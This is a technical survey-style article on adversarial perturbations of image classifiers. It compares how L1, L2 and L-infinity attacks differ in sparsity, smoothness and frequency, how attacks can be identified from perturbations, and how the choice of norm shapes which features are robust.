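The ratio of the L2 norm to the L-infinity norm compares the whole perturbation with its largest single change. On CIFAR-10, the ratio is 1 when only one value changes and $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55.4$ when every value changes by the same amount. The square of the ratio is the number of values that would give the same L2 norm if each changed by the largest amount. Gaussian noise has a ratio of about 15, because the largest of 3,072 random draws is typically between three and four standard deviations.

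The table gives these measures for the four perturbations worked out earlier from the gradient $(4, 2, -2, 1)$. Each perturbation is rescaled to whole numbers, which doesn't change any of the measures.

| Norm the attacker minimises | Shape | Share changed | Gini | Hoyer | L2 / L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| L2 | (4, 2, −2, 1) | 100% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
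| L1.5 | (16, 4, −4, 1) | 100% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 25% | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The share of changed values doesn't distinguish the first three perturbations, although they differ a lot. The norm ratio separates L-infinity from the others but hardly distinguishes L1.5 from L1, because it depends heavily on the largest change.

### Measuring smoothness by blurring

None of these measures depends on where the changes are. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels can turn a smooth pattern into noise without changing any number in the table.

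Blurring hardly alters a smooth pattern and flattens a jagged one. Eilers and colleagues therefore score a perturbation by how much blurring changes it, with a minus sign so that higher scores mean smoother:

$$T(\delta) = -\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,\left|C_\alpha(\delta) - \delta\right|\,d\alpha.$$

Here $C_\alpha(\delta)$ is the perturbation after a blur of strength $\alpha$, and the exponential weight keeps the strongest blurs from dominating the score. There are two kinds of blur, Gaussian smoothing and a filter that removes detail above a cutoff frequency. Another score uses no blur. It predicts each pixel by linear extrapolation from its neighbours' values and slopes, and penalises the L2 norm of the prediction error.

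As defined, these scores depend on a perturbation's size as well as its shape, because doubling every change doubles the difference the blur makes. An L1 attack generally needs a larger L2 norm than an L2 attack to raise the loss by the same amount (0.225 versus 0.18 in the four-number example). Its perturbation could therefore score as less smooth partly because it is larger.

### Sparsity and smoothness from p = 1 to p = 2

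Eilers and colleagues attacked nine architectures. Five were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The other four were transformers, which split the image into patches and learn how the patches relate: two sizes each of ViT and Swin v2. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), Flowers102 and German traffic signs. They tested $p$ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, plus 1.01, using L1-APGD at $p = 1$ and the Frank-Wolfe attack of Boreiko and colleagues for all other values.

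They ran the attacks on both normally trained and adversarially trained models. In the adversarial training, three quarters of each batch were perturbed images, with $p$ drawn at random between 1 and 2 for each image.

For each model, dataset and $p$, the researchers looked for the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value, for example from 90% to 30%. With the usual fixed budgets, one attack might look more spread out only because its budget let it reduce accuracy more.

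Averaged over models and datasets, smoothness rose with $p$ and levelled off at about $p = 1.4$. Sparsity, measured by the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, generally fell as $p$ rose, most steeply between $p = 1.4$ and $p = 1.8$. But both measures also peaked at around $p = 1.3$, which the linear account does not predict. For the adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest value in the range.

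The researchers attribute the peak mainly to the change of algorithm at $p = 1$. That could explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not why sparsity is lower just below 1.3, where all the perturbations came from the same attack. The Frank-Wolfe update is a possible cause. Near $p = 1$ each of its targets changes only a few values, but if the gradient selects different values at different steps, the average of the targets changes many. The peak would then come from the attack rather than the norm.

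The choice of algorithm matters near $p = 1$. Although L1-APGD is meant to produce sparse perturbations, on most models it changed a larger share of the pixels than the Frank-Wolfe attack at $p = 1.01$, both before and after adversarial training. (The paper's text is inconsistent about which attack is sparser, but its plotted pixel counts show that the Frank-Wolfe attack is.) L1-APGD's dense early steps may be the cause. Changing more pixels doesn't make L1-APGD a worse attack, since it is designed to raise the loss within an L1 budget.

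Adversarial training made successful attacks less sparse. Attacks near $p = 1$ had to change almost the whole image, and attacks on the ViT models had to change a high share of pixels even without adversarial training. Eilers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects especially well against sparse perturbations. That seems plausible for these models, which were trained on perturbations from the same range of $p$, but it may not hold for models trained only against L-infinity perturbations.

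The pixel counts probably also exaggerate the effect. An attack needs a larger L1 budget to reduce a robust model's accuracy to a third, and because pixel values are limited, a larger budget has to be spread over more of them. The counts also include changes too small to matter.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) supports the more general point that an L1 budget limits the total change without fixing how successful attacks distribute it. The study varied a cap on how concentrated L1 perturbations could be, which changed both how often the attacks succeeded and what the perturbations looked like. It also found that the cap has to be part of the optimisation, as attacks that respected it at every step did up to 88 percentage points better than attacks that clipped a finished perturbation to fit.

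Eilers and colleagues also looked for the value of $p$ that best combines sparsity with smoothness. They rescaled the curve for each measure to run from 0 to 1, then picked the $p$ whose lowest score was highest. For convolutional networks, the best value was close to 1.3. For transformers, it was usually 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more, and for one Swin model it rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training. Overall, they recommend 1.3 to 1.5, which includes the 1.5 that Boreiko and colleagues chose by looking at pictures. The exact optimum is only a rough guide, because the rescaling gives a measure that barely varies with $p$ as much influence as one that varies a lot.

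### Norm ratios on CIFAR-10

The study by Eilers and colleagues only goes up to $p = 2$. For L-infinity, *Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024) provides the most direct measurements. They ran PGD on three ResNet-50 models with an L2 budget of 0.25 and an L-infinity budget of 0.03, and recorded the smallest and largest ratios of L2 norm to L-infinity norm among the perturbations that fooled the model.

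| Model | Ratio under L2 PGD | Ratio under L-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4.6 to 14.4 | 43.6 to 55.4 |
| Trained against L2 | 3.3 to 14.3 | 45.8 to 55.4 |
| Trained against L-infinity | 1.6 to 7.3 | 45.4 to 55.4 |

The ranges in the two columns are far apart. Squaring a ratio gives the number of values that would produce the same L2 norm if each moved by the perturbation's largest amount. For the regular model, this number was 21 to 207 for L2 perturbations and at least 1,900, out of 3,072, for L-infinity perturbations. Even the most evenly spread L2 perturbation had a slightly lower ratio than Gaussian noise. The same experiment on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, gave very similar ranges.

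A one-step L-infinity attack should have a ratio of 55.4 on every image. Garaev and colleagues found ratios as low as 41.9 on the regular model. Pixel limits probably explain most of this shortfall, so a PGD perturbation with a ratio of 43.6 isn't good evidence that the gradient changed sign during the attack.

The L2 perturbations against the L-infinity-trained model are the most concentrated in the table. If PGD used its full L2 budget of 0.25, the largest change to any value ranged across images from $0.25/7.3 \approx 0.034$ to $0.25/1.6 \approx 0.16$, or about 40 brightness steps out of 255. Every perturbation would then lie outside the L-infinity ball of about 0.03 that the model had trained on. This makes sense, since an L2 attacker can get past a model that resists small changes everywhere by making a few large ones. The same budget spread evenly over the image would change each value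 by only 0.0045.

These ranges are limited evidence because each depends on only the two most extreme images, and the typical ratio could be anywhere in between. The ranges also cover very different shares of the test set. L2 PGD fooled the regular model on 86% of images but the L-infinity-trained model on only 10%, so the latter's range of 1.6 to 7.3 describes a small group of images that were easy to attack.

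### Are L-infinity attacks harder to resist?

Garaev and colleagues conclude that L-infinity perturbations are much harder to resist than L2 perturbations, even though the two look alike to people. In the experiment above, the L2-trained model misclassified 52% of images under L-infinity PGD and 8% under L2 PGD. The L-infinity-trained model misclassified 44% and 10%, respectively. L-infinity attacks also changed the models' internal representations more. In the L2-trained model, the correlation between the representations of clean and attacked images was 0.98 under L2 PGD and 0.75 under L-infinity PGD.

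The two kinds of attack had very different budgets. An L-infinity perturbation that moves every value by 0.03 has an L2 norm of $0.03 \times 55.4 \approx 1.66$, which is 6.6 times the L2 attacker's budget of 0.25. Garaev and colleagues point out this mismatch and suggest that it could explain why the L-infinity attacks did better, but in their conclusion they still treat the norm as the cause.

Whether the best L2 or L-infinity attack is stronger depends on the budgets. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.0045 fits inside the L2 ball of radius 0.25, so the best L2 attack is at least as strong on any model. An L2 ball of radius 0.03 fits inside the L-infinity ball of radius 0.03, so there the best L-infinity attack is at least as strong. When neither ball contains the other, the stronger attack depends on the model.

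Their own results show that the size of the budget can change which attack is stronger. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 kept 81.3% accuracy with an L2 budget of 0.25 but only 66.3% with a budget of 0.5. That is slightly below the 68.3% it kept under L-infinity PGD with a budget of 0.025, even though the larger L2 budget was still little more than a third of the L2 norm that the L-infinity attacker could use. This comparison is also uneven, because the L2 attack ran for 100 steps and the L-infinity attack for 5. The L2-trained model still did worse under L-infinity, with 54% accuracy against 75% under L2. So the evidence shows that the commonly used L-infinity budget is more demanding than an L2 budget of 0.25, but not that L-infinity perturbations are harder to resist in general.

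### Is adversarial noise high-frequency?

The common description of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise fits ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 reasonably well, but it doesn't hold in general. Perturbations often look like fine static, and we can test whether they are high-frequency with a Fourier transform, which writes a perturbation as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, and the highest frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next.

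In principle, the norm could affect which frequencies a perturbation contains. An L2 step rescales the gradient, so it keeps the gradient's mix of frequencies. An L-infinity step keeps only the signs, which turns gradual changes into abrupt ones and adds high frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) encountered this in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* when they tried to confine attacks to a chosen frequency band. Their L2 perturbations stayed inside the band, but the sign step pushed part of each L-infinity perturbation out of it. A change to a single pixel, the extreme L1 case, contains every frequency in equal amounts.

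In practice, L2 and L-infinity attacks have shown similar frequency patterns. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, computed the spectra of successful perturbations on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The spectra were very similar for L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and a one-step L-infinity attack, with power low at the lowest frequencies and rising toward the highest. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested three L-infinity attacks and the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, and found that all four depended on much the same frequencies on a given type of model.

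Maiya and colleagues also report no difference between the norms, but their measure is less suited to detecting one. They analysed the gradient of the model's top score with respect to the perturbation. The norm affects where they computed this gradient, but the gradient doesn't include the sign step, which is where L-infinity would add high frequencies.

The dataset and the way the model was trained affect a perturbation's frequencies more than the choice between L2 and L-infinity does. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 models. For a normally trained model, the perturbations contained all frequencies in roughly equal amounts, so they were high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained model, the perturbations shifted toward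 low frequencies, with spectra similar to those of natural images.

Maiya and colleagues found that on the larger images of ImageNet and TinyImageNet, gradients were already strongest at low and middle frequencies before any adversarial training. The pattern persisted when they shrank the images and when they switched to another architecture, so they attribute it to the data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) likewise reports that perturbations for a standard ImageNet model relied less on high frequencies than those for a standard CIFAR-10 model.

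This seems to conflict with the rising spectra that Shao and colleagues found on ImageNet pictures. Part of the disagreement may come from how they combined the power at each frequency, which their paper describes as a sum over all orientations in one place and as an average in another. With a sum, even white noise would appear to rise toward high frequencies, because there are many more wave patterns at high frequencies than at low ones. Three quarters of the patterns within their frequency limit have frequencies above half that limit.

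The frequencies that make a perturbation effective also depend on the network's architecture. Chen and colleagues passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through a filter that let through progressively higher frequencies. For convolutional networks, accuracy first rose to about 40% as the picture became clearer, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation came through. For transformers, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) traces the high-frequency tendency to the small filters of convolutional networks. It found no such difference between architectures on MNIST, whose digits consist mainly of low frequencies.

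Even when perturbations are mostly high-frequency, removing the high frequencies is a poor defence. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, depend heavily on middle and high frequencies, and that filtering these out disrupts the attacks. But an attacker who knows about the filter can use other frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested L-infinity PGD confined to either low or high frequencies on models that take both images and text. Both versions often succeeded, as did the unrestricted attack. Yin and colleagues explain the failure of JPEG compression as a defence in the same way. Their normally trained model was vulnerable at all frequencies except perhaps the very lowest.

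*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that white-box attacks adapt to whichever frequencies a model is sensitive to. How the attacker builds the perturbation can also restrict its frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image's compressed code in a generative model instead of its pixels, then uses the decoder to turn the altered code back into an image. The resulting perturbations are mostly low-frequency, while those from gradient attacks on pixels contain more high frequencies.

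There is less evidence for L1. *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models against L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks, then added single wave patterns to test images. The models were vulnerable to different frequencies, and the paper infers that the three types of perturbation differ in frequency. But the experiment measured how the models reacted to fixed noise, not the spectra of the perturbations themselves. The smoothness scores from Eilers and colleagues are closer to a direct measurement, because one of the scores is computed by filtering out high frequencies. The lower scores near $p = 1$ fit the broad spectrum expected from isolated pixels, although those perturbations are also larger, which may explain some of the difference.

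## Whether a perturbation reveals how it was made

Garaev and colleagues measured norm ratios on a regular CIFAR-10 model that were so far apart for L2 and L-infinity PGD that a single threshold could identify a perturbation's norm. The attack algorithm and the attacked model could also leave a mark. Two algorithms with the same norm may use different losses, step sizes and stopping rules. The model supplies the gradient, and the frequency measurements already showed that normally trained and adversarially trained models lead to different perturbations. Defenders, however, rarely have the perturbation itself, only the attacked image, in which the picture varies far more than the perturbation does.

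### The mark of the algorithm

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to name the attack behind an image. They used five attacks:

- PGD under L-infinity
- the attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW) under L-infinity, which compares the correct logit with the highest wrong one
- CW under L2
- DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps toward it
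- a patch attack, which confines an L-infinity perturbation to a small square

Clean images were a sixth class. The attacks targeted four convolutional architectures (ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19), and the L-infinity budgets were 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The table gives the percentage of each class that the network identified correctly on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 images in 200 categories. "Estimate" means a perturbation recovered from the attacked image by a method described below.

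| Class | CIFAR-10: image only | CIFAR-10: image and perturbation | CIFAR-10: image and estimate | Tiny ImageNet: image and perturbation | Tiny ImageNet: image and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| CW, L-infinity | 33.4 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 92.7 | 57.7 |
| CW, L2 | 73.4 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 66.3 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 64.0 | 75.3 |
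| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| All | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

Some of the rise from 57.5% to 94.2% is trivial, because the perturbation of a clean image is zero everywhere. But the network also identified every kind of attack much better when it was given the perturbation.

The rows for PGD and CW under L-infinity are the best evidence that the algorithm, and not only the norm, detectably affects the perturbation. Both attacks used the same norm and the same three budgets. If their perturbations were indistinguishable, the two percentages couldn't add up to more than 100, but on CIFAR-10 they add up to 171.5. Step sizes may partly explain this. PGD took 100 steps of 0.01 with a largest budget of 0.063, so clipping alone could have set many values to the limit. CW took smaller steps and used a different loss.

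The experiment can't isolate the effect of the norm in the same way. The closest pair is CW under L2 and under L-infinity, but the L2 version ran for 1,000 steps instead of 100 and had no fixed budget. It used a constant to balance the perturbation's size against its success.

Souri and colleagues also examined which parts of the attacked network each attack affects. For each filter, they measured the average size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights and compared it with the filter's normal value. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, PGD, CW under L2 and the patch attack mostly affected the final layers. DeepFool affected earlier layers, and CW under L-infinity affected almost all of them. PGD is an L-infinity attack, but its profile was closer to that of CW under L2 than to that of CW under L-infinity. Some of the differences between the profiles may reflect the strength of the attacks,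 since the ResNet-50 kept 2.1% accuracy under PGD, 13.5% under CW with L-infinity and 79.0% under the patch attack.

### The mark of the norm

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*. They ran PGD under both L2 and L-infinity, with 250 steps and the same rule for the step size. They also ran the fast gradient sign method and Square Attack, both under L-infinity, and a universal patch attack. Every attack except the patch had four budgets, which made 17 classes. Given the true perturbations, a network correctly identified both the attack and the budget 99.4% of the time.

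Twelve of the 17 classes are L-infinity attacks with the same four budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255, so this result confirms that the algorithm affects the perturbation in a detectable way. The network must also have rarely confused the two versions of PGD, because even if all its errors had been on L2 perturbations, it would have misclassified only about 3% of them.

The network may have distinguished the two versions partly by size. The L2 budgets ran from 0.25 to 2.0. If the images had the standard ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.5, and changing every value by 8/255 gives about 12. Most of the L-infinity perturbations were therefore much larger than any of the L2 ones. Nicholson and Emanuele considered whether the network was just measuring the amount of noise. They plotted two measures of image quality against each other and saw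 no obvious clusters by attack, but noted that this didn't rule out the possibility. Size was probably a useful clue, since the network also identified the budget almost perfectly, and the budget is a size. The norm ratios are better evidence that the norm affects more than a perturbation's size, because rescaling a perturbation doesn't change them.

The contribution of the attacked model is harder to assess. Nicholson and Emanuele also compared the wrong labels that PGD and Square Attack produced under L-infinity and found very similar distributions. Pictures of a tench (a kind of fish), for example, most often received the same wrong label under both attacks. The wrong label therefore seems to depend mostly on the attacked model's decision boundaries, and the network couldn't have used it to identify the attack.

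But all of these perturbations came from attacks on one undefended ResNet-50. Souri and colleagues used four architectures and showed that a network can recognise an attack across several models when its training data include all of them. This leaves open whether the network would recognise the same attack on a new model. An adversarially trained model would be a harder test, because such training changes a perturbation's frequencies so much.

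### Recovering the perturbation from the image

Both groups' networks did much worse without the perturbation. Nicholson and Emanuele's network averaged 54.8% on images alone, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points across four training runs. Both groups therefore tried to estimate the perturbation by reconstructing the clean image and subtracting the reconstruction from the attacked image.

Souri and colleagues trained a reconstruction network $G$, so the estimate for an attacked image $x'$ is $r = x' - G(x')$. The network has no shortcut connections that could carry the perturbation straight to its output. A second network receives $r$ together with $x'$ and names the attack. The two networks train together on a sum of four losses:

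- the error in naming the attack
- the L1 distance between $G(x')$ and the clean image, with a weight of 0.01
- the L2 distance between their internal features in a separate, pretrained network, with a weight of 0.1
- the error of a fixed image classifier on $G(x')$, with a weight of 1

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.2% with either the estimated or the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 95.7% with the true perturbation to 85.5% with the estimate, mostly because the network identified far fewer of the CW attacks. Souri and colleagues suggest that more varied pictures are harder to reconstruct, and that the fixed classifiers gave a less useful training signal because they were only about 65 to 68% accurate on clean images.

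The first loss also trains $G$, so the estimate can differ from the true perturbation by keeping whatever helps the second network identify the attack. For DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, the estimate gave 75.3% accuracy and the true perturbation only 64.0%. An estimate computed from the image can't contain more information than the image and its true perturbation do together, so joint training probably made the relevant clues easier to find. Without the feature and classifier losses, accuracy was still 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

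Nicholson and Emanuele used a much simpler reconstruction, JPEG compression. The difference between the attacked image and its compressed version gave 85.05% accuracy on the 17 classes. Compressed sensing, which rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels, gave 55.4%. The JPEG estimates worked worst for small budgets and led to more mistakes on L2 PGD than on the L-infinity attacks. After the researchers added four L2 budgets from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy fell to 72.1% with JPEG estimates, compared with 97.2% for the true perturbations. JPEG also discards some of the image's real detail, which ends up in the estimate and can probably hide a faint perturbation.

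A classifier can also work without an estimate if its features are good enough. In *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Moayeri and Feizi passed attacked images through SimCLR, an image encoder trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the 2,048 numbers it produced. With 25 examples of each attack on ImageNet, the classifier told eight types apart with over 40% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. The eight included PGD under L2 and L-infinity as well as attacks that recolour or slightly warp the image. The features therefore carry some information about the attack type, but the accuracy is far too low to identify individual attacks reliably.

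### Sending each image to a specialist

If a classifier can recognise the type of perturbation, a defender can send each image to a model trained against that type. This is appealing because such a specialist usually withstands its own type better than a single model trained on several norms does. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a defence of this kind, PROTECTOR. Its first stage predicts the perturbation type, and its second stage labels the image using a specialist adversarially trained against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR did over 5% better than earlier adversarially trained defences against the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

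Among other defences, *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) combines separately robust experts, and *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* uses a single network with a separate normalisation branch for each perturbation type.

PROTECTOR relies on different attacks producing different distributions of images. Maini and colleagues prove this for a toy task and support it with experiments on several L_p attacks and on common corruptions. It seems plausible for CIFAR-10 because the perturbations have such different shapes.

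On some tasks, however, a perturbation doesn't reveal which attack made it. Tramèr and Boneh analyse a two-class problem with one strong input, which usually has the same sign as the label, and many weak inputs that each lean slightly toward the label. An L1 attacker can reverse the strong input, and an L-infinity attacker can reverse the lean of all the weak ones. After either attack, the strong input points to one class and the weak inputs to the other. An L1 attack on one class produces the same distribution of inputs as an L-infinity attack on the other, so no first stage could tell them apart. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least one half, and this bound also applies to a two-stage pipeline.

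### Attacking both stages

Maini and colleagues also prove that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the first stage and fooling the specialist that follows. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets show how this could work. L-infinity training gives little protection against L1 attacks, so an L1 attacker would want the image sent to the L-infinity specialist. But a perturbation that closely resembles an L-infinity one has to be spread over the whole image. The L1 budget then lets each value change by only about an eighth of the L-infinity budget, which the specialist should usually withstand. If the attacker makes a few large changes instead, the first stage should classify the perturbation as L1 and send the image to the L1 specialist.

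However, the attacker only has to change the first stage's output, which it may be able to do without making the perturbation resemble another type. If the first stage is an ordinary neural network, a small additional perturbation might be enough, leaving most of the large changes in place. The trade-off then protects the model only to the extent that the first stage is itself robust. If the attacker could fool the first stage without weakening its attack on the specialists, an image would be safe only if every specialist withstood the attack, and accuracy under L1 attacks could fall to that of the L-infinity specialist or lower.

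Attacks on detectors, which only have to tell attacked images from clean ones, suggest that this is a serious problem. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) presented an attacker that targeted both the classifier and the detector, and a training procedure that made the detector more resistant. Moayeri and Feizi attacked their own ImageNet detector with L2 PGD at a budget of 2.0. The detector was much easier to evade before adversarial training, which raised its robustness by 32%, to 71.7%. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues found the same weakness in systems that assign each input to a main model or to one of several experts. A perturbation can send inputs to the wrong expert.

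Adding random noise to the images might protect the first stage, but the evidence is discouraging. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) compared defences that perturb the input or the network and found that attacks transfer between them, so an attacker who knows that a defence uses perturbations does not need to know which kind.

A fair test of a two-stage defence gives the attacker full access to both networks, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does for detectors. Let $g$ be the first stage and $f_k$ the specialist for type $k$. For each specialist, the attacker solves

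$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f_k, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) = k, \;\; \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The first stage's choice is a predicted label and has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces the condition on $g$ with a term that rewards a high predicted probability for type $k$. With three norms and three specialists, this makes nine attacks per image, and the image counts toward union accuracy only if all nine fail. An attack that follows the gradient through only the chosen specialist would miss perturbations that succeed by changing the choice. The gain of over 5% therefore depends on how strong the attacks on the first stage were, and a stronger joint attack could reduce or reverse it.

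## How the norm decides which features are robust

Each specialist in a two-stage defence trains against one norm and often fails under the others, possibly because the norm determines which image patterns a model can rely on. A pattern that survives every small L-infinity perturbation may disappear under a small L1 perturbation, so the specialists would have to learn different patterns. A short calculation shows this for linear classifiers, but it is still a hypothesis for deep networks, where one step of the argument needs experimental evidence.

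### Useful features and robust features

The usual definitions of robust and non-robust features come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation, and that ordinary training does not penalize a model for using them.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. There are two classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and each feature is scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

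$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if a correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma.$$

The infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach. Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature non-robust if the attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative. Both definitions average over the data, so even a robust feature can fail on some images.

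The second definition depends on $\Delta(x)$, the set of allowed perturbations, which Ilyas and colleagues leave open. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses an L2 ball. Using an L1 or L-infinity ball instead, or changing the radius, can make a robust feature non-robust or the reverse, so a feature can only be called robust for a given norm and radius. The data matter too. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) defines both usefulness and robustness relative to a particular distribution.

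Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions also admit some odd cases. Suppose $x_1$ always equals the label and $x_2$ is always 0. The feature $x_1 + 10x_2$ predicts the label perfectly, but moving both inputs by 0.1 can change it by 1.1, which is enough to reverse its sign. The feature therefore counts as non-robust at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, although all its predictive power comes from the robust feature $x_1$. They say that their experiments rule out this explanation for the non-robust features they found.

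### The worst-case margin

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Its margin on an input with label $y$ is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w \cdot \delta$. By the same Hölder argument that gave the best attack on a linear loss, the attacker can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where L_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. The worst-case margin is therefore

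$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} y\big(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b\big) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \epsilon\|w\|_q.$$

A linear classifier has the same weights everywhere, so the attack lowers the margin by the same amount on every input. The robust usefulness of a linear feature is therefore its ordinary usefulness minus $\epsilon\|w\|_q$.

An L-infinity attacker can lower the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Every extra input the classifier uses adds to that sum, so robustness favours relying on a few strong inputs. An L1 attacker can lower the margin by $\epsilon$ times the largest absolute weight, so robustness favours spreading the weight over many inputs. An L2 attacker can lower the margin by $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the weights.

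### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

Suppose an input has 101 coordinates and no noise. The first coordinate equals the label $y$, so it carries a signal of 1. Each of the other hundred equals $0.1y$. A classifier can predict $y$ perfectly from the first coordinate alone or from the sum of the other hundred.

Each classifier tolerates any perturbation smaller than its margin divided by the dual norm of its weights. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1 and a single weight of 1, so its dual norm is always 1 and it tolerates perturbations below 1 in any norm. The classifier that sums the hundred weak coordinates has a margin of 10. Its weights have an L1 norm of 100, an L2 norm of 10 and an L-infinity norm of 1, so it tolerates perturbations below 0.1 in L-infinity, 1 in L2 and 10 in L1.

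When scaled to unit variance, the two features are the same function of the label, so they are equally useful and nothing about them would lead ordinary training to favor one. The table also includes two classifiers that use all 101 coordinates.

| Weight on the strong coordinate | Weight on each weak one | Tolerance in L-infinity | Tolerance in L2 | Tolerance in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
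| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11 |

The best possible classifier is in the first row for L-infinity, the third for L2 and the last for L1. No classifier in the table withstands both an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and an L1 budget of 5. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable in a noisy version of this task.

Under L-infinity, each unit of positive weight on a coordinate adds that coordinate's signal minus $\epsilon$ to the worst-case margin. At a budget of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the strong coordinate (signal 1) adds 0.8 per unit and each weak one (signal 0.1) subtracts 0.1, so the best weight on the weak ones is zero. At a budget of 0.05, each weak coordinate adds 0.05 per unit, so giving it positive weight still helps. L-infinity robustness therefore favours a sparse classifier only when the budget exceeds some of the signals.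 Under L1, the worst-case loss of margin depends only on the largest weight, so even a very weak coordinate can receive as much weight as the strong one without increasing that loss.

The gap grows with the number of weak coordinates. With ten thousand of them, each with a signal of 0.01, the classifier that sums them tolerates perturbations of 0.01 in L-infinity, 1 in L2 and 100 in L1. More generally, Tramèr and Boneh show that if $d$ coordinates have signals that shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$, reversing them all takes a perturbation whose L_p norm is proportional to $d^{1/p-1/2}$. This norm grows with $d$ for $p$ below 2 and shrinks for $p$ above 2.

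The same arithmetic works for the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. If a feature adds up $k$ pixel values, each averaging $s$ above a common midpoint in one class and $s$ below it in the other, its ordinary signal is $ks$. The attacker can remove at most $k \times 8/255$ under L-infinity, $0.5\sqrt{k}$ under L2 and 12 under L1. Dividing these amounts by $k$ gives the smallest $s$ at which the feature stays robust. The values of $s$ here are in brightness steps of 1/255 and ignore the pixel limits.

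| Values in the feature | Signal needed under L-infinity | Under L2 | Under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 3,072 | 8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

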